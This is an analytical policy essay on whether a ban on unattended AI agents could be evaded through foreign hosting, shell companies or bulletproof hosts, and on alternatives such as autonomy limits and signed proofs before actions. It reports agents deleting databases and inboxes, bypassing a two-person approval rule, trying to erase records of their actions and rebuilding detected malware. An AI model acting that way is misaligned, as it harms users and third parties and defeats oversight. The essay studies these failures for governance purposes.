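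A payment company could check refunds by the pottery shop's agent as a broker checks a trading program's orders. It could refuse any refund larger than the customer's original payment, reject a second refund for the same mug, and stop all refunds once they reached $300 in a day. These checks would block an $1,800 refund for an $18 mug at three in the morning. But they would still let the agent issue correct $18 refunds all night while the owner slept, and a ban on unattended agents is supposed to prevent that.

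## Can national limits be escaped by moving abroad?

A payment company's refund limit, a broker's order checks and a host's identity checks work because these companies have to obey the law wherever they do business. If one country banned unattended agents and others didn't, a deployer could try to move part of the agent abroad. How much this would help depends on what moves, because the owner, the customers and the money often stay in the country with the ban.

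### Four ways out

The table applies the four main routes to the pottery shop. The costs are rough, and the figure for a foreign company is invented.

| Route | Extra cost | Skill needed | What still ties the agent to the banning country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a server abroad | About $5 a month | Choosing a country from a menu | Owner, bank, customers |
| Download a foreign open-weight model | Nothing with a gaming computer, otherwise about $1,000 a year | An afternoon with a computer | Owner, bank, customers, and the computer itself |
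| Make a foreign company the deployer | Perhaps $2,000 a year | A lawyer or accountant | Owner, customers, and usually a bank |
| Use decentralised computing | Little money, but slow replies | Some programming, and a crypto wallet | Owner, bank, customers, and the exchange that sold the coins |

An owner in Ohio who runs a scaffold on a server in Singapore is still a deployer in Ohio and still has to obey the ban. The owner mainly gains time, since investigators may need a foreign government's help to get the host's records. A review for President Obama in 2013 found that other countries' requests to the United States for such records took about ten months on average. But an American owner would gain little by using an American host's data centre in Singapore, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to hand over records they control, wherever they store them, if investigators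 have the right warrant or order.

The second route leaves the shop where it was but puts the model's developer out of reach. On a 100-megabit home connection, the small Qwen model would take about 23 minutes to download and Kimi K3 about 31 hours. The US government could try to make Hugging Face, an American company, remove the files, but it would have much less power over ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China.

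Setting up a foreign company is more of a legal trick. The owner pays a company in a permissive country to handle the shop's email, and that company runs the agent. Suppose this halves the chance of being caught, from 10 to 5 per cent, because an inspector first has to work out who controls the company. With the earlier $20,000 fine and $500 for concealment, the owner's expected cost is

0.05 × $20,000 + $500 + $2,000 = $3,500

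which is more than the $2,500 it costs to break the ban at home. The trick suits the large insurer better, since it could save $12 million a year by moving its claims work to a foreign subsidiary. A legislature that foresaw this could make the insurer responsible for any agent that decides its customers' claims, wherever the agent runs.

Decentralised computing removes the single host. On some networks, strangers rent out spare processors for cryptocurrency. Petals, a research project, splits one model among many volunteers' computers. Each computer runs a few of the model's layers and passes the result on. Its developers reported speeds of up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 300-token apology to a customer would take about 50 seconds, which is fast enough for a shop at night. But the developers warn that other people's machines process the user's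 data, which in this case would include customers' letters. The scaffold, which holds the passwords for the mailbox and refunds, still has to run somewhere the owner trusts.

All four routes work better for a deployer with fewer ties. An anonymous hobbyist with no customers, shop or local bank account would leave hardly anything behind.

### Two views of borders on the internet

In the 1990s many people expected the internet to make national laws unenforceable online. *Law and Borders* (1996), by David Johnson and David Post, argued that online activity had little to do with physical location, so no government had a good claim to regulate it or much ability to do so. If a country banned a website, the site could move abroad and its readers could still visit it.

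Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu replied in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that governments rarely need to reach the person abroad, because they can put pressure on local intermediaries such as internet providers, search engines, banks and card networks. One of their main examples is Yahoo, whose American site let people auction Nazi memorabilia. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from the auctions. Yahoo said this was impossible, but experts told the court that network addresses would identify about 70 per cent of users in France. Yahoo also had a French subsidiary with assets that a court could seize. Yahoo removed the items in early 2001, while still disputing the order in an American court.

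Goldsmith and Wu accept that a determined user can get around such control, but most people won't bother if doing so is expensive or tedious. The condition for compliance represents this difficulty as c, the cost of evasion. The sanctions on Tornado Cash reduced its use by raising c, and the American law on offshore gambling relied on the same idea.

### A data haven in the North Sea

HavenCo tried to put the first view into practice. In 2000 the company began offering hosting from Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform about seven miles off the English coast, whose occupants had declared it an independent country. HavenCo promised to keep customers' data out of reach of other governments' courts, though it banned spam, hacking and child pornography.

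James Grimmelmann tells HavenCo's story in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012). The company attracted only about a dozen customers, mostly gambling sites. Its connection to the rest of the internet was slow and depended on companies on land, which British law could reach. One founder, Ryan Lackey, left in 2002 after falling out with the family that ran Sealand, and publicly described the business as a failure in 2003. HavenCo's website disappeared in 2008.

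HavenCo failed without any government having to raid its platform. But its failure only partly supports Goldsmith and Wu, because it was due in large part to poor management and a lack of customers. Most companies had little reason to pay extra for a server at sea, and the pottery shop would have even less, because its courier, bank and buyers would all still be on land.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

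"Bulletproof" hosts are a harder test because they have many customers. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) uses the term for providers that cultivate a reputation for ignoring complaints and police inquiries. Martin (2026) reports in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* that one of them, Virtualine, boasted on a hacking forum about how much abuse it had ignored. A deployer who wanted to run a fraudulent agent could rent from such a host and expect it to ignore the victims' complaints.

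The European Union sanctioned one of these hosts, Stark Industries, and its two owners on May 20, 2025, for enabling Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* reports that Stark had moved most of its Russian network addresses to a new Moscow firm in April. On May 8, the press published a leak of the coming sanctions. Nine days after the sanctions took effect, Stark's parent company announced that it had transferred everything to a new brand, THE.Hosting. The legal entity behind the brand was WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective" and thought that leaving out the parent company might have been a critical gap.

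The new brand still depended on companies in the Netherlands, which kept it within reach of Dutch law. In May 2026 Dutch investigators arrested two IT entrepreneurs on suspicion of violating the sanctions and searched three offices and two data centres, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations*. They seized more than 800 servers, and the host told its customers that the data on them was permanently lost (KrebsOnSecurity (2026)). The seizure took a year, but it disrupted the hosting, which the sanctions listing had not done.

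Aeza, a Russian host, shows what happens when governments don't act together. The United States sanctioned it in July 2025, and Britain and Australia followed in November. The November round also covered Hypercore, which had taken over some of Aeza's addresses, and a separate Russian host called Media Land (SecurityWeek's *US and Allies Sanction Russian Bulletproof Hosting Service Providers*). The EU had still not listed Aeza when the investigative news site VSquare looked into it, so Aeza could keep operating there. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes criticism of a German network company for continuing to connect Aeza to the internet. The EU hadn't used its laws against the German company, although it was clearly under EU jurisdiction.

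*Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (SecurityLab, 2026) reports a later investigation by the Qurium Media Foundation. Aeza's main network had about 6,400 addresses at the end of 2022. By September 2026, Aeza and a related company were using more than 137,000, and eleven legal entities held over two thirds of them. The sanctions didn't shut the network down, though some of the growth came before them and Qurium doesn't claim that criminals use all the addresses.

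Media Land did worse, though perhaps not because of the sanctions. Its director's hosting service collapsed in late April 2026, five months after the United States, Britain and Australia imposed them. According to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), a Russian court record from that month shows him appealing against house arrest in a payment fraud case. If the arrest caused the collapse, the country where he lived shut down a service that three foreign governments had been unable to stop. His customers left, and newer providers moved into the market.

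In October 2026 the FBI seized Virtualine's web address. Kapko's *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (2026) reports that researchers had traced almost a fifth of that year's illicit payments for bulletproof hosting to the company. Seizing a web address takes down the site where a company sells its services, but it doesn't by itself switch off any servers, and it is too early to know how many customers Virtualine lost. Governments have also acted against services that hide where a connection comes from. The United States sanctioned one in July, two months after a European operation took down its equipment (SC Media, *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs*, 2026).

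These cases mostly support Goldsmith and Wu where a government was willing to act and controlled the place where the machines or people were. Elsewhere, the hosts changed names faster than governments could list them. An unattended agent would be even easier to move than a host, because moving it means transferring a scaffold and some text files rather than thousands of addresses.

### Laws that reach abroad

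The EU AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it. Suppose a company in Lyon sends job applications to a contractor in Morocco, whose agent ranks them. The contractor is a deployer under the Act even though it has no office or server in Europe, and the oversight duties for hiring systems will apply to it from December 2027. The Act's preamble says the rule is meant to prevent this kind of outsourcing and refers to output "intended" for use in the Union, so a hobbyist in Texas whose agent wrote a blog post that someone happened to read in Berlin would probably not be covered.

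The Act also requires many foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, has a simpler version of this duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text would require a foreign developer to name an agent for service of process, a permanent U.S. resident who accepts legal papers on its behalf, before making an AI system available in the United States. The Attorney General would publish a register of these agents and could ask a court to stop an unregistered developer from deploying its systems in the country.

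A representative makes a foreign developer easier to sue but not easier to collect from, because the bill doesn't require the representative to hold money or pay a judgment. If Moonshot ignored the duty, an American court could order it to stop offering Kimi K3, but the order wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

The bill's provision on deployers is likely to matter more. If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise can't be held liable for the harm, the deployer could be liable in its place. So if a Chinese model's defective design led the pottery shop's agent to harm a customer, the customer could sue the shop. The shop could then try to recover the money from the developer, with little chance of success. This applies Goldsmith and Wu's method to liability, with the deployer as the local party. It would give American businesses a reason to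 avoid developers who can't be sued. But the bill is unlikely to pass, since AI bills have made little progress in this Congress, as Axios notes.

### Collecting from someone with nothing to seize

A country can write its law to cover the whole world, but courts elsewhere generally refuse to collect another government's fines. If s is the chance of actually collecting a fine, the condition for compliance becomes

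p × s × F + c > b

Suppose investigators are certain to identify a foreign deployer but have only a 5 per cent chance of collecting the $20,000 fine. The expected penalty is then $1,000, which a deployer who saves $6,000 a year by running the agent without supervision can ignore.

Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet, roughly €100 million in total since 2022. Clearview says it has no place of business in the EU and isn't subject to EU privacy law. When it ignored the French order, the French regulator added €5.2 million for non-compliance but still had no easy way to collect the money. In 2024 the Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Personal liability could matter if the directors travelled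 to Europe or held property there.

A government has more power over a company that wants to sell in its country. In August 2026 the European Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Companies that sell to millions of Europeans, or expect to sell in Europe later, have good reason to answer.

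If a foreign deployer has no assets or business to lose, a government can only block the agent or bring criminal charges. It can order local banks, hosts and websites to refuse the agent, provided they can recognise it. It can also charge the deployer and wait for them to travel to a country that will arrest them. These measures are worth the effort against a ransomware gang, but prosecutors would not spend years pursuing someone whose agent had only issued a small refund.

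### How far governments disagree

A shared ban would close most of these routes, but governments are far from agreeing on one. At a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina in September 2026, the United States pressed other countries to take a hands-off approach to AI and not to set up new bodies to oversee it (Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026)). All the members, including China and Russia, backed the resulting principles (The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026)). The principles are not binding, and G20 leaders were due to consider them at a summit in December.

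*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) is milder than the American position. Ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector first and to keep new regulation for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". The text doesn't mention new regulators, although The Star reported that it discourages them. It also tells members to preserve their national sovereignty and develop their own policies. The principles wouldn't stop a country from banning unattended agents, because it could argue that software acting without anyone's approval is a novel consideration, but they do nothing to make its neighbours follow.

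The EU endorsed the principles while stepping up its own enforcement. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Fortune reported that it was adding 38 people to its AI Office that summer. The information requests were its first use of these powers and could lead to formal investigations (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). But the powers cover developers' duties and a short list of prohibited practices, which doesn't include running an agent unattended.

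China relies more on control of its own network. Under its 2023 rules for AI services offered to the public, the internet regulator can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. Its restrictions on OpenClaw applied to particular workplaces, while some local governments were subsidising the program. Running an agent unattended is therefore broadly legal in all three places at present, and owners would have a reason to move abroad only after a ban.

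### What a treaty would add

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models whose training used more than a set amount of computing. Supporters like this approach because AI chips come from a few suppliers, so inspectors can find, count and withhold them. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train a model, and a few add one above which nobody could.

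The choice of threshold matters a great deal for cheap agents. If Alibaba trained the small Qwen model on as many tokens as it reported for the previous generation, the rule of thumb for training gives

6 × 3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²³ operations

A treaty with a threshold of 10²¹ or 10²³ would have covered that model, but a threshold of 10²⁴ would not. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, so governments would have to lower the threshold regularly to keep covering a model that can run a shop.

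Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers above a threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Better security would make it harder to steal a closed model's weights. A pause could also keep stronger open-weight models from appearing, leaving deployers with roughly the models they have today.

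For agents that people can already build, what they have today is enough. Training thresholds don't apply to running a finished model.

An agreement aimed at these agents would have to cover hosts, payments and evidence instead. The closest precedent is probably the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards for banks' customer checks and publicly lists countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion, which gives those governments a reason to improve. A similar arrangement could extend the identity checks and record-keeping discussed earlier to hosts in other countries. It could also commit governments to answer each other's requests for evidence in days rather than months, and to act at the same time against a host such as Aeza.

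Countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and many apply the same test to other kinds of legal help. If France banned unattended agents and the United States didn't, an American court would probably help in a case where an agent had broken into a French hospital's computers, but probably not in one where the agent had only run unattended.

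## Is a ban worth having if some people will evade it?

No foreseeable treaty would stop everyone with a gaming computer or a server abroad from deploying unattended agents, so some people would evade any ban. A ban could still be worth having. People steal, cheat on their taxes and drive drunk despite the laws against these things, and hardly anyone proposes repealing those laws. The value of a ban that some people evade depends on how much harm the people who obey it would otherwise have caused, what they give up by obeying, and how the ban changes what everyone else does.

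### The case for a leaky ban

The cognitive scientist Marcus opposes a permanent ban on superintelligence but wants faster action on agents. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), written after Anthropic disclosed new incidents in October, he called on the US government to order a temporary recall, like those for cars with defective brakes.

A ban could make mainstream agents safer even if some people evade it. Car recalls have a similar effect. Some owners ignore the letter, but dealers stop selling the faulty model and most of the cars on the road become safer. Under a ban, mainstream companies would offer the pottery shop's owner only assistants that wait for approval, and the owner would have to go looking for one that doesn't. Companies selling services for unattended agents would lose most of their paying customers and the money to improve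 their products.

The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which defends open-weight models, asks whether restricting access controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". This is a good objection if the worry is a determined attacker. But a ban meant to stop ordinary businesses from leaving refunds to software would achieve most of its aim by controlling who can do so easily.

A law can also change what people consider normal. About one American driver in seven wore a seat belt in the early 1980s, before states began requiring it, and about nine in ten do now, although the chance of being stopped on any one trip is tiny. Publicity campaigns and dashboard alarms helped too. If some agents were illegal, insurers might refuse to cover losses they caused, and accountants might warn clients against using them.

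Finally, a ban gives prosecutors a charge to bring after an agent causes harm. According to Techdirt, after the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Perplexity case, the hard part of applying hacking law to an agent is working out which person is responsible. A ban could make the deployer responsible simply for letting the agent run unattended. In *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026), Arthur Goldstuck, who runs a South African research company, says the only workable guardrails for AI companies carry "serious consequences, like jail time".

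### The case against

Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that a US ban on open-weight models would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". A Tech Policy Press article that takes the other side quotes him and compares his argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Amodei makes a similar objection to banning American businesses from using such models. The argument also applies to a ban on unattended agents, because a careful insurer would rehire its claims reviewers while a fraudster would keep using agents.

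Supporters of open weights have adapted the slogan. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports their argument that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", and that good people need open models to defend themselves. They can point to the Hugging Face breach. The Washington Examiner's *The ‘dangerous’ AI models are the ones saving us* reports that the company's defenders first tried models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the models' safety protections repeatedly blocked them. A ban on unattended agents could also slow defenders, because a person who takes ten seconds to approve each step can approve only 360 an hour, far fewer than hundreds of attacking agents can take.

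A ban would also cost small businesses more than large ones, relative to their size, because a large company can pay staff to approve its agents' actions. Nathan Lambert makes a related argument about open models in Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. He considers them the only counterweight to the growing power of Anthropic and OpenAI.

A ban would also increase secrecy. The public knows about many agent failures because companies reported them. OpenAI, for instance, has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, according to Mawson. If reporting an incident meant confessing to a crime, companies would report less, and hobbyists would have a reason to move from hosted models to private ones.

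A rule that people break daily without consequence may also weaken respect for rules that authorities can enforce. American drivers widely ignored the national 55-mile-an-hour speed limit before Congress abolished it in 1995. An owner who got used to ignoring a ban on unattended agents might take a duty to keep records less seriously. The ban would also punish an owner whose agent had sent only correct refunds. Reason objects similarly to the Sanders-Casar bill, saying that it bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

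### How much depends on who does the harm

Suppose 1,000 deployers run unattended agents, and a ban persuades 900 of them to stop. If every agent does the same amount of harm, the ban removes 90 per cent of it. If each of the 100 evaders does k times as much harm as each of the others, the share removed is

900 ÷ (900 + 100k)

| Harm by each evader, compared with each complier (k) | Share of harm the ban removes |
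|---|---|
| The same | 90% |
| 9 times as much | 50% |
| 100 times as much | 8% |
| 1,000 times as much | 1% |

These figures assume that compliers stop doing any harm and evaders do as much as before. If requiring approval prevented only half of the compliers' harm, every percentage in the table would halve. Evaders might also do more harm after moving to models without safeguards. In the third row, a 10 per cent rise in their harm would exceed all the harm the ban prevented.

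Even so, a low percentage doesn't show that a ban is worthless. About half of the people killed in American cars weren't wearing a seat belt, though only about a tenth of people ride without one. The law still protects those who buckle up because of it.

The same goes for agents. Suppose each complier saved $6,000 a year by leaving the agent alone, and the agent did $10,000 of harm to other people. The ban would then be worth

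900 × ($10,000 − $6,000) = $3.6 million

a year before the cost of enforcement, as long as the evaders behaved no worse than before. If each complier's agent did only $1,000 of harm, the ban would lose $4.5 million on the same 900 people, and it would still be a bad idea if nobody evaded it. The number of evaders therefore settles less than either slogan suggests.

Evasion matters much more when a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose each agent independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. A ban that cut the number of agents from 1,000 to 100 would lower the yearly chance of at least one disaster from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. That would be a large reduction, but the remaining risk would still be intolerable.

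In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because releasing one would, in Barnett's view, be almost impossible to reverse. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so containing it after release would mean monitoring even small groups of chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI.

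*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) also supports stopping the leading laboratories, but sees no need to ban open weights as well. It argues that today's open models can't start a cycle of self-improvement, and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them for it. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models. If the argument is right, the worst danger comes from a handful of companies that a government can find, and a ban could remove most of that danger even if thousands of hobbyists ignored the ban. But that would last only until someone published a model comparable to those companies' models.

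### What the incident records show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports of events involving agents and other autonomous systems. Among those in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 involved real harm. Attacks account for 44 of the 81, and failures without an attacker for 34.

The split between the 44 and the 34 doesn't show who would evade a ban and who would comply. An attacker may hijack a law-abiding company's agent with hidden instructions, and an approval step might stop that. The catalogue also counts an espionage campaign and a deleted folder as one record each, and criminals rarely publish their results. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against reading the counts as failure rates.

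In the catalogue, real harm occurred in 54 per cent of the records involving fully autonomous agents and in 8 per cent of those involving agents that needed approval. This gap is not strong support for a ban, because it mostly reflects how the events came to light. Of the 25 records in the approval group, 23 are weaknesses or demonstrations that researchers reported, and none of these involved real harm. The other two records did.

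Approval doesn't prevent every failure, either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and finds all 12 both where users took part in each step and where agents worked more independently. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The more autonomous cases did include harm to people who had never used the agent and actions nobody could undo.

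Several well-known failures involved deployers who would probably obey a ban. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a Replit agent that deleted a company's live database and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol that erased its user's home directory. It also covers the deletion, mentioned earlier, of a Meta safety director's inbox. But these agents mainly hurt their own deployers, who have good reason to add an approval step even without a law.

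A ban is easier to justify when outsiders are harmed, as Hugging Face was. PBS reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to delete records of what they had done, and that Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents. All three companies have too much to lose to defy a ban openly. Small businesses might cause such harm too. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated companies run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. Under pressure to recover losses, the agents often made harmful choices, such as turning to the dark web. A simulation can't show how often a real shop's agent would do this.

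At the other extreme, no ban would have persuaded the deployers behind a Russian espionage operation to stop. Mawson cites Anthropic's account of the operation, in which agents rebuilt their malware whenever security software detected it.

A ban that some people evade could plausibly still prevent a good share of the outages, leaks and break-ins that careless but law-abiding deployers cause, though it would do little about espionage and fraud.

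### Duties that grow with autonomy

A government could choose something narrower than a flat ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests allowing models onto the market only if they pass safety tests. But as Tech Policy Press points out, such reviews require a ban on the models that fail, and some people would evade that ban too if the weights were open. Testing a model also can't show whether a deployer will supervise it.

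Osogami would regulate how long an agent acts alone. The developer or deployer would tell a regulator which actions the agent may take, how many it may take before a human steps in, and what evidence shows that shorter runs are safe. The limit could then rise gradually. In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row once enough evidence shows that every run of T − 1 actions carries very low risk.

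Suppose the regulator counts only actions that affect the outside world, an option Osogami suggests. Looking up an order wouldn't count, but a refund and an apology would count as two actions. With a limit of 20, the pottery shop's agent could settle ten complaints before the owner had to check its work. The owner couldn't double the limit by having two agents work together, because their actions would count toward the same limit. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance.

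The evidence would be hard to collect. Even if only two kinds of action count, a run of 20 actions can go about a million (2²⁰) different ways, ignoring the amounts and recipients. Nobody could test them all, so a regulator would have to accept a sample. It would take about 3,000 runs without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong. A software company could do that testing for all its customers, but a single shop couldn't. Even then, one in 1,000 would be far too high a risk of human extinction, which is Osogami's main concern.

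The scheme works poorly for coding agents because one shell command can start a program that sends a thousand emails. Osogami considers an agent unfit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended to check one by one. On a strict reading, this would rule out mini-SWE-agent and much of today's coding software.

Osogami also suggests that the agent count its own actions and stop at the limit. In an ordinary scaffold, however, the deployer could delete that counter as easily as the approval step. A payment company could keep its own count and hold the eleventh refund until the owner confirmed it. But the company wouldn't see the agent's emails or courier bookings, so enforcing a joint limit would require several companies to recognise the same agent and share records about it. Osogami concedes that malicious users will find loopholes and relies on legal penalties to deter them. People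 could therefore evade the scheme much as they could a flat ban, but it would be less restrictive for those who comply, because an agent with a good record could run for longer.

### Controlling the action instead of the agent

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from how institutions control doctors. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but prescribing a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence. An agent could likewise plan freely but be unable to carry out a high-risk action without independent proof that the required conditions are met.

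For a refund, it might work like this:

1. The shop's agent tells a central service, the hub, that it wants to refund $18. The hub replies with a one-time number and a list of the proofs it needs.
2. The agent contacts the order system, the courier and the payment company. Each checks one fact and signs its answer, including the one-time number and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, the number and the expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. It refuses unless everything is in order.
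4. The hub sends the refund itself or gives the agent a permit for that refund only, and records the decision.

The rule could be very short:

```
allow refund if
    order.paid >= refund.amount
    and payments.already_refunded == 0
    and courier.damage_reported
```

The agent carries the proofs but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the signing keys. Like a broker's checks on trading orders, the method works with any model and can block a wrong refund, but it doesn't stop the agent from running unattended. It probably catches errors more reliably than an owner who approves every request without reading it.

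It would work only if the payment company refused every refund that lacked the hub's permission. Otherwise an agent with the owner's password could request refunds from it directly. The courier and the order system would also have to answer requests for proof at any hour, and they may have little reason to pay for that unless a law or a customer requires it.

Salfeld-Nebgen, who has built a proof of concept, acknowledges several limits. Somebody has to decide which actions are risky enough to cover. The hub can confirm that the courier signed a damage report, but not that the mug was broken. An agent can also divide a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. For example, a fraudster's agent could follow every rule while it opens a shop, buys advertising and takes orders for mugs it never sends. Collecting the proofs also takes time and money, which makes sense for a controlled drug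 but perhaps not for every $18 refund.

The tool an agent uses also affects what a record of the user's consent can expose. In the inbox case, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* finds that the record could have exposed each unapproved deletion if the agent had used a dedicated email tool. If the agent had used a shell, the record could have exposed only an unapproved command, not which emails the command deleted. A check at the email provider would avoid this problem, because the provider can see which messages a request would delete, whatever tool sent it.
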